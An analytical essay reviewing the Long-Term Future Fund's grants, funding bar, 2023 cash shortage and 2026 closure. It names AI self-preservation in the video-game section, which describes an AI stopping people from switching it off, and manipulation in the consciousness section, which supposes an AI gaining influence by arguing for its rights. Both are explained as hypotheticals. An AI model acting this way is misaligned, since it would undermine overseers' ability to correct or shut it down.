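Two grants were harder to connect with AI safety. Robert Long, a philosopher, received $10,840 for travel to a workshop on whether current and near-term AI systems might be conscious. The participants would apply scientific theories of consciousness to existing systems and produce a report. Parikh worried that people might create many copies of AI systems and treat them in ways that people would consider immoral after enough thought. He found it troubling that so few researchers were working on this.

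A reader of the report doubted that the project fell within the fund's remit. To the reader, whether today's models are conscious seemed a small part of whether AI will ever be conscious, and an AI system could cause human extinction whether or not it was conscious. Someone outside the fund replied that mistakes in either direction would be dangerous. If people wrongly believe that AI systems are conscious, they may waste huge resources on the systems' welfare, and a system that argues for its own rights could gain influence over them. If people wrongly deny that AI systems are conscious, they could cause an enormous moral catastrophe.

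The reply gives good reasons to care about the question in the long run, and the fund's remit was the long-term future, which includes more than preventing extinction. The reply is less convincing on why anyone should study current models, which it calls only "a reasonable bet" for someone who wants the wider problem solved eventually. That may have been enough to justify a grant of $10,840.

In February 2022 the fund granted Stephen Grugett, James Grugett and Austin Chen $200,000 to build Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Linchuan Zhang, who was doing his first substantial evaluation, supported the grant because of the team, not because of prediction markets as such. He expected it to move three engineers of roughly Google quality into work on the long-term future and to support a cohesive software team, which he thought effective altruism lacked.

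In his notes from March 2022, he wrote that he had felt shaky about the grant but now felt "really good". The team was adding features very quickly, and many people in the community used the site. By June 2023 he was more confused about the grant's value, even though he thought Manifold was doing as well as he had expected or somewhat better. Low interest rates and high startup valuations had ended, and effective altruism had lost so much funding that $200,000 was "arguably much more costly" than before. He was still broadly glad that Manifold existed.

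The loss of funding changed what else $200,000 could fund, though Manifold itself was no worse. If the fund had saved the money until 2023, it could probably have funded something better, but hardly anyone foresaw the collapse of FTX. Evaluators call a judgement *ex ante* if it is based on what people could have known at the time, and *ex post* if it is based on what happened later.

Zhang used these terms for another grant, to Solomon Sia, who was looking into better regulation of prediction markets in the United States. He continued to believe it was good ex ante, but was "still a bit confused" about how happy to be with it ex post. (The write-up gives this grant as $71,000 and the table as $138,000, again without an explanation.)

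### A video game that never appeared

In July 2022, the fund granted Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the stop-button problem. An AI system pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. If its designers reward it for being switched off, it may try to get itself switched off instead. The game would explain this problem to the public and to people in science and engineering.

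Almost two years later, Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, searched for the game and found only the fund's database entry. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator, and had since abandoned it. Nicolae argued that the grant would have been poor value even if the game had come out, because Robert Miles had already explained the problem clearly in videos from 2017. Nicolae estimated that the same money could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children.

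The grant's main evaluator replied, agreeing that the grant was bad in retrospect, although the developer might still publish something. The evaluator was almost certainly Habryka, since he mentioned the years of engineering he had wasted at Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs. But he called such projects "extremely high variance" and said that most early-stage ventures produce nothing. The fund had also made the grant at the peak of 2022's abundant funding, when good opportunities were extremely hard to find and the bar was lower. He probably wouldn't make the grant again.

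High variance is a fair defence in principle. If one in ten such games succeeds, the grant is worth making when a success is worth more than $1 million. Evaluators at the fund disagreed about what a success would be worth. One said that *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days but, as far as he knew, almost no traceable effect on AI safety. Habryka knew several people who had found ideas about AI safety through the game, and guessed that it had been worth over $100,000.

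A commenter in *Review of Past Grants* found a weakness in this defence. Nobody can predict whether a game will become popular or change anyone's mind, but a developer has much more control over whether the game exists at all, so that "shouldn't be a big roll of the dice". A funder can also protect itself by paying in stages, which the fund hadn't done here. One of its staff said that staged payments might have been a good idea, though agreeing on the criteria could double the time needed to evaluate an application. He believed the developer had put in the promised hours, and was reluctant to demand the money back when nobody had defined satisfactory progress in advance.

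A mediocre proposal could pass because money was abundant, but that doesn't excuse the lack of staged payments, which would have taken evaluators' time rather than grant money. One missing game isn't enough evidence to judge whether the fund's speculative grants were good bets overall. That would require a fair sample of them, including the successes.

### What is known about upskilling grants

Such a sample would be most useful for upskilling grants, which pay people to study or practise so they can move into AI safety. The fund made dozens of these grants during the sixteen months, ranging from $1,000 for three months of training to $110,000 for a year. A reader of the report asked what share of the recipients were doing useful work in the field several years later. Another said he and other grantmakers would be extremely interested in the answer, because it would affect how often they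 recommended this path.

The fund had nothing public to share, but its light internal checks suggested that the grants were often "pretty useful". It was planning retrospective evaluations with outside groups to reduce bias. A member of the team added that the fund had been making upskilling grants for only one or two years. After the reader pointed out one from early 2019, the team member corrected himself and said the fund had been making a large number of them for only a few years.

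The evaluations were still missing in mid-2024. A staff member wrote in the discussion of the video game that the fund had commissioned some work but was "unhappy with the results", and that better evaluation should be a priority for the next half year. He didn't say what was wrong with the work. A weak evaluation would be a good reason not to publish it, but without more detail, donors can't tell whether the problem was with the evaluation or the grants.

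The MATS figures are a poor substitute because MATS chooses its participants from a large pool and gives them a mentor, colleagues and a place to work, while someone with an upskilling grant may be studying alone at home.

An earlier review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), assessed the outcomes of 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, after the recipients had at least two years to produce something. Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

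| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, but didn't show how he got this figure. In his table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, or 11 of 17 (65%) if the six he couldn't judge are excluded. He at first found the 30 to 40% rate disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

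These are one person's impressions, based mostly on brief internet searches. When Sempere followed up on some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he found that several had done unpublished or hard-to-find work. This is a reason to be careful with Nicolae's broader complaint about independent researchers who hadn't published papers. It matters less for the video game, which was meant for the public and so has failed if nobody can find it.

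His ratings also measure success against expectations, not reduction in risk. He rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles as more successful than expected because average views of Miles's videos about AI alignment rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. It remained uncertain whether those viewers became researchers or donors.

Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. With so few grants, this could be chance. If the pattern is real, funders should expect more failures among upskilling grants, whose recipients are by definition new to the work, and perhaps start with a few months' money rather than a year's. They could also ask applicants to show some work first, as Sempere pointed out, although that favours people who can afford to work for free.

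## The funding bar and the shortage of money

The funding bar, the average score that an application had to exceed, limited how many unproven applicants the fund could support. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. Bergal arrived at the 2.5 bar after FTX collapsed, by looking at how much money the whole field had left and what still needed funding. The managers made the later increases because the fund itself was short of cash.

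The funding bar depends on the fund's budget and the applications it receives. Let *C*(*b*) be the total cost of all the applications that score above a bar *b*. A fund with *M* dollars to spend can afford to set its bar where *C*(*b*) = *M*. The bar has to rise if donations fall, or if more good applications arrive and donations stay the same. In 2023, the fund had both fewer donations and better applications.

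Bergal and colleagues calculated that the 2.5 bar would have excluded 28% of the grants, by number, that the fund made earlier in 2022. They assumed that managers had scored consistently, so that a 2.3 in March 2022 meant the same as a 2.3 a year later. This is doubtful, because a manager who thought an application was clearly above a bar of 2.0 had little reason to work out whether it deserved 2.4 or 2.8. The true share could be higher or lower.

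### What more money would have bought

A charity's best projects usually get funded anyway, so an extra donation pays for a marginal grant, one that would otherwise have just missed the funding bar. Donors may assume instead that their money pays for an average project, or even the best one. In its August 2023 post, the Long-Term Future Fund tried to show them what marginal grants looked like. Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and grouped them by how much money the fund would need to reach them. He and Zhang picked some at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional grants.

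| Money for six months | Bar | Example of a grant this money would add | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a researcher with a machine learning doctorate to develop a new interpretability method | $120,000 |
| $5M | 2.5 | Nine months' support for a gifted recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher | $75,000 |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | A year's grant for a computer science PhD, whose earlier upskilling grant had produced little, to move into agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents) | $85,000 |

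In August 2023 the bar was 2.9, which fell between the first two rows, so the fund was turning away some applicants like the master's graduate. Few donors would be upset to lose the grant in the third row, but the grant in the second row is harder to give up because the applicant is talented and already has a senior collaborator.

Zhang also described a common type of borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants six to twelve months of funding for a project that their mentor likes but the fund's managers don't. The applicant has been to some effective altruism events and is above average but not exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind was just above the bar before November 2022 and slightly below the later bar of 2.5.

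Because managers scored carefully only near the bar, the ranking is least reliable at the top, which includes much of the $1M tier. One grant in that tier gave a former research manager $32,000 to take four months off, deal with a repetitive strain injury and explore independent research. This may have been a better use of money than the work on safety evaluations, since the descriptions leave out most of what managers knew about the applicants, but the scores aren't reliable enough to tell. Zhang and Parikh also warned that the final ranking probably didn't match any one manager's views very well.

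The fund let its bar move this much partly because it didn't save money from one year to the next. It evened out spending over a few months, but if it received a windfall it would look for more applications and lower the bar. The managers said they weren't experts on when the field should spend its money, and that donors could earn more by investing unspent money than a charity could by keeping it in a bank account. Donors had also complained about funds that were slow to pay out.

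These are decent reasons not to build up a large endowment, but weaker reasons not to hold a reserve of about six months, which would have protected applicants from a sudden drop in donations even if nobody predicted it. The policy relies on donors to do the saving and to give more when money is short. In early 2023 they gave less, because the same events had hurt them too.

### One month's money in the bank

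The fund's spending averaged about $1 million a month from March to May 2023. On 3 July it had $992,870.53 in reserve, or about one month's spending, and wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. In the meantime, the managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that were above the funding bar. Bergal expected to make several of these grants after the fundraising.

Some applicants didn't know about this. A commenter on the report had just spoken to an applicant who had never heard of the measure and suspected that their application was on hold. The commenter asked whether the fund had notified the people affected. Another applicant had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over four months without a reply. Someone from the fund apologised for missing the emails and said that an explanation should have just arrived. Notice matters because applicants who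 know about a hold can look for other funding or take a job.

The shortage coincided with the fund's separation from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Bergal and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's 2022 money at about 45%. Zhang, posting as Linch (2023), put it at 40% in a fundraising appeal at the end of August 2023. Neither explained the difference, which is about $0.4 million of the $7.4 million donated that year.

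The managers wanted small projects to be able to disagree with Open Philanthropy without worrying about losing their funding. They also wanted to avoid sharing its mistakes, though Zhang didn't expect the fund's outlook to change much. Another concern was that an extra dollar from an ordinary donor to the LTFF could lead Open Philanthropy to give the fund a dollar less and spend it on its own projects. Open Philanthropy wanted fewer entanglements with EA Funds, partly to protect its reputation, and also liked the idea of more independent funders. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy, so her departure as chair was part of the separation.

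Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the fund with a six-month match. It would add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million. During the match, Open Philanthropy was therefore providing two-thirds of the new money, a larger share than before. The fund became more independent in that other donors now decided how much of the $3.5 million it received.

Linch calculated the gap for the next six months as follows:

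- Needed: $1 million a month for grants, plus $0.2 million towards running costs, or $6.2 million.
- Expected: $0.7 million from individual donors, which the match would triple to $2.1 million.
- Shortfall: $4.1 million.

The expected donations would use up $1.4 million of the match and leave $2.1 million. Another $1.05 million from donors would claim the rest, bringing in $3.15 million including the match. The last $0.95 million would have to come from unmatched donations. So the fund was asking for $2.7 million in total, $2 million more than it expected individuals to give. The calculation leaves out any remaining reserves. It also depends on $1 million a month being the right amount to spend, which was Bergal's estimate based on the 2.5 bar.

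### How urgent the shortage was

Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including the match, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. Many SERI MATS participants had applied for money to continue their research, and they couldn't wait long for an answer. Habryka was much less sure about the value of anything beyond about $2 million. His reservations about the fund had also kept him from raising money for it publicly.

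Parikh guessed that $100 given immediately was as useful as $140 given three months later, or about $350 given six months later, when the match would have ended. He stressed that these were gut impressions. Most of the jump to $350 comes from losing the match, which turned $100 into $300. Apart from the match, a donor who waited would have to give 40% more after three months but only about 17% more after six to be as useful. Parikh seems to have expected a severe shortage that would ease once people made their end-of-year donations.

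One commenter found even the 40% hard to believe. Most of the grants were stipends for 6 to 12 months, so the fund could pay half at the start and the rest when more money came in. As a donor, the commenter would rather support 14 researchers this way than 10 paid up front. Zhang replied that independent research on a 12-month grant is already quite rough. People funded for only three months would spend much of that time looking for jobs, and some would leave for universities or companies. He added that the fund could plan around $100,000 in its account, but not around $140,000 that a donor was privately considering giving later.

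Zhang's first point is a good reason not to pay everyone in three-month instalments, but it doesn't rule out doing so for some grants during a shortage. An applicant on hold has even less certainty than one with three months' pay. Zhang's second point is stronger, because if the later money never arrived, the fund would have 14 half-finished projects.

By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, counting only money received and extremely credible promises. The match brought this to $3.3 million, enough to spend about $550,000 a month. That would cover everything in the $1M tier and about half of the $5M tier. Linch no longer considered the fund "very funding constrained" for the next six months, although it had only a little over half of what it wanted to spend.

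### Fewer grants of the same size

The following payout report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, shows how the fund adjusted.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 months | 11 months |
| Paid out | $12.16M | $5.36M |
| Paid out per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Grants per month | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Mean grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
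| Acceptance rate, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |

Monthly spending fell by 36%, entirely because the fund made fewer grants. The average grant size held steady, with no sign of the stipend cut that Habryka had considered, though the average could also have held steady if stipends fell while projects got longer.

According to the official figures, the acceptance rate almost halved. But if the earlier rate was about 28%, as the monthly application numbers suggest, the drop was closer to a third.

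Staff time, as well as money, may have limited how much the fund granted. According to Zhang and colleagues, donors eventually claimed the whole match, so the fund must have received at least $5.25 million from the match and the donations that unlocked it, nearly as much as it paid out in the eleven months. Some of the money probably arrived too late to spend by March, but with so few staff hours, the fund may also have struggled to spend it faster.

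The bar rose a few more times in 2023 and peaked around September, at a level the managers didn't publish. By the time the payout report came out in June 2024, the bar was back to about its early 2023 level. The managers also became stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what happens inside a neural network, because other funders were now paying for it.

A grant could be approved without every manager's agreement. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people interested in AI safety, received $99,330. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers who studied it closely weren't convinced that it met the bar. Some managers worried that the group was running too many projects and that poor websites might put newcomers off the field. The grant passed on a vote. If one manager loved a proposal and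 the others felt neutral about it, the fund generally preferred it to one that everybody mildly liked, because it thought the first kind was more likely to turn out exceptionally well.

### An outside evaluation

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and advises them where to give, examined the fund in 2023 while deciding which grantmakers to rely on for its recommendations. Its researchers asked each grantmaker for information, identified the questions that would decide their choice, invited comments on those questions and then investigated them. They spent about 10 researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and discussion.

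Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund and gave it half the budget of a new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. The researchers thought that the LTFF had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money, and they knew of no clearly better option for donors. But they also thought the fund needed to improve the "quantity, diversity, and quality" of the reasoning it recorded for its grants and to answer applicants faster. They blamed both problems mainly on its difficulty in keeping up with the growth in applications.

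The other half of the budget went to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which made fewer, larger grants. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, judged that Longview's processes had less room for improvement than the LTFF's, but that money given to the LTFF was more likely to reach projects nobody else would fund. He couldn't say which fund would do more good with an extra dollar.

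This is a useful endorsement of the fund's process but weak evidence about its results. The researchers had compared only two funds in the area, so "no clearly better option" is a low standard. Townsend acknowledged that his team had limited expertise in catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can and EA Funds also belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. The criticism of the fund's written reasoning is serious because outcomes in this field take years to appear, so that reasoning is most of what an outsider can check.

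### The closure

The LTFF closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. By then it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. The sixteen months covered by the 2023 report account for about two-fifths of those grants and a third of the money.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed for reasons other than a lack of money. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explained that other grantmakers had set up large programmes for the kind of work the LTFF used to support almost alone, and that funders were discussing how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. He thought the field mainly needed people who could notice neglected ideas and act on them quickly. He believed full-time grantmakers find this hard because they spend too little time doing research or building organisations themselves. He and the other managers also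 had other work they considered more valuable.

Parikh's last reason was legal. Many of the grants that excited him most went to individuals or companies, or came close to political advocacy, and these created the most risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was responsible for the fund. He found that he was increasingly choosing which grants to consider based on what the Centre could easily handle. He thought this tradeoff was reasonable for the Centre, but he didn't want to make it.

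He didn't want to hand the fund's name to a new team, because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. This is consistent with one person having decided most small grants. His view also implies that donors can't assume a successor will choose equally well or badly.

The managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other longtermist projects. They planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had just started. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, each funder chooses which evaluators to follow, and funders who want to support the same project split the cost. Habryka's organisation waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter welcomed this but said the larger conflict was in choosing who would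 get the grants, since many recipients in such a small field would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding. Lightcone Commons has since decided its first round of grants.

The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched as the LTFF's successor. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and concentrates on AI safety and governance, covering pandemics and nuclear war only where they overlap with AI. Its grants will typically be below $150,000. EA Funds argues that the field will soon have more money than organisations able to use it, and cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. Small early grants, it says, would help people start those organisations in time.

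Full-time staff are an obvious solution to the slow replies and sparse records of 2023, and Parikh agreed that small grants benefit from dedicated staff. But the new fund does not have people who spend most of their time on AI safety work choose its grants, which was what he valued most about the old fund.

EA Funds has promised quarterly reports that break down grants by cause and explain representative ones. The totals will include private grants. The first report is due before the end of 2026 and had apparently not come out by early December.

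Giving What We Can has not transferred its recommendation to the new fund. According to its *Transformative AI Fund* page, it sees the old managers' decision to give up roughly $1 million as a good sign but wants to see some grants first. Longview is also closing its fund, which leaves Giving What We Can without either of the funds it chose in 2023. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one ready for evaluation, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. It plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027.
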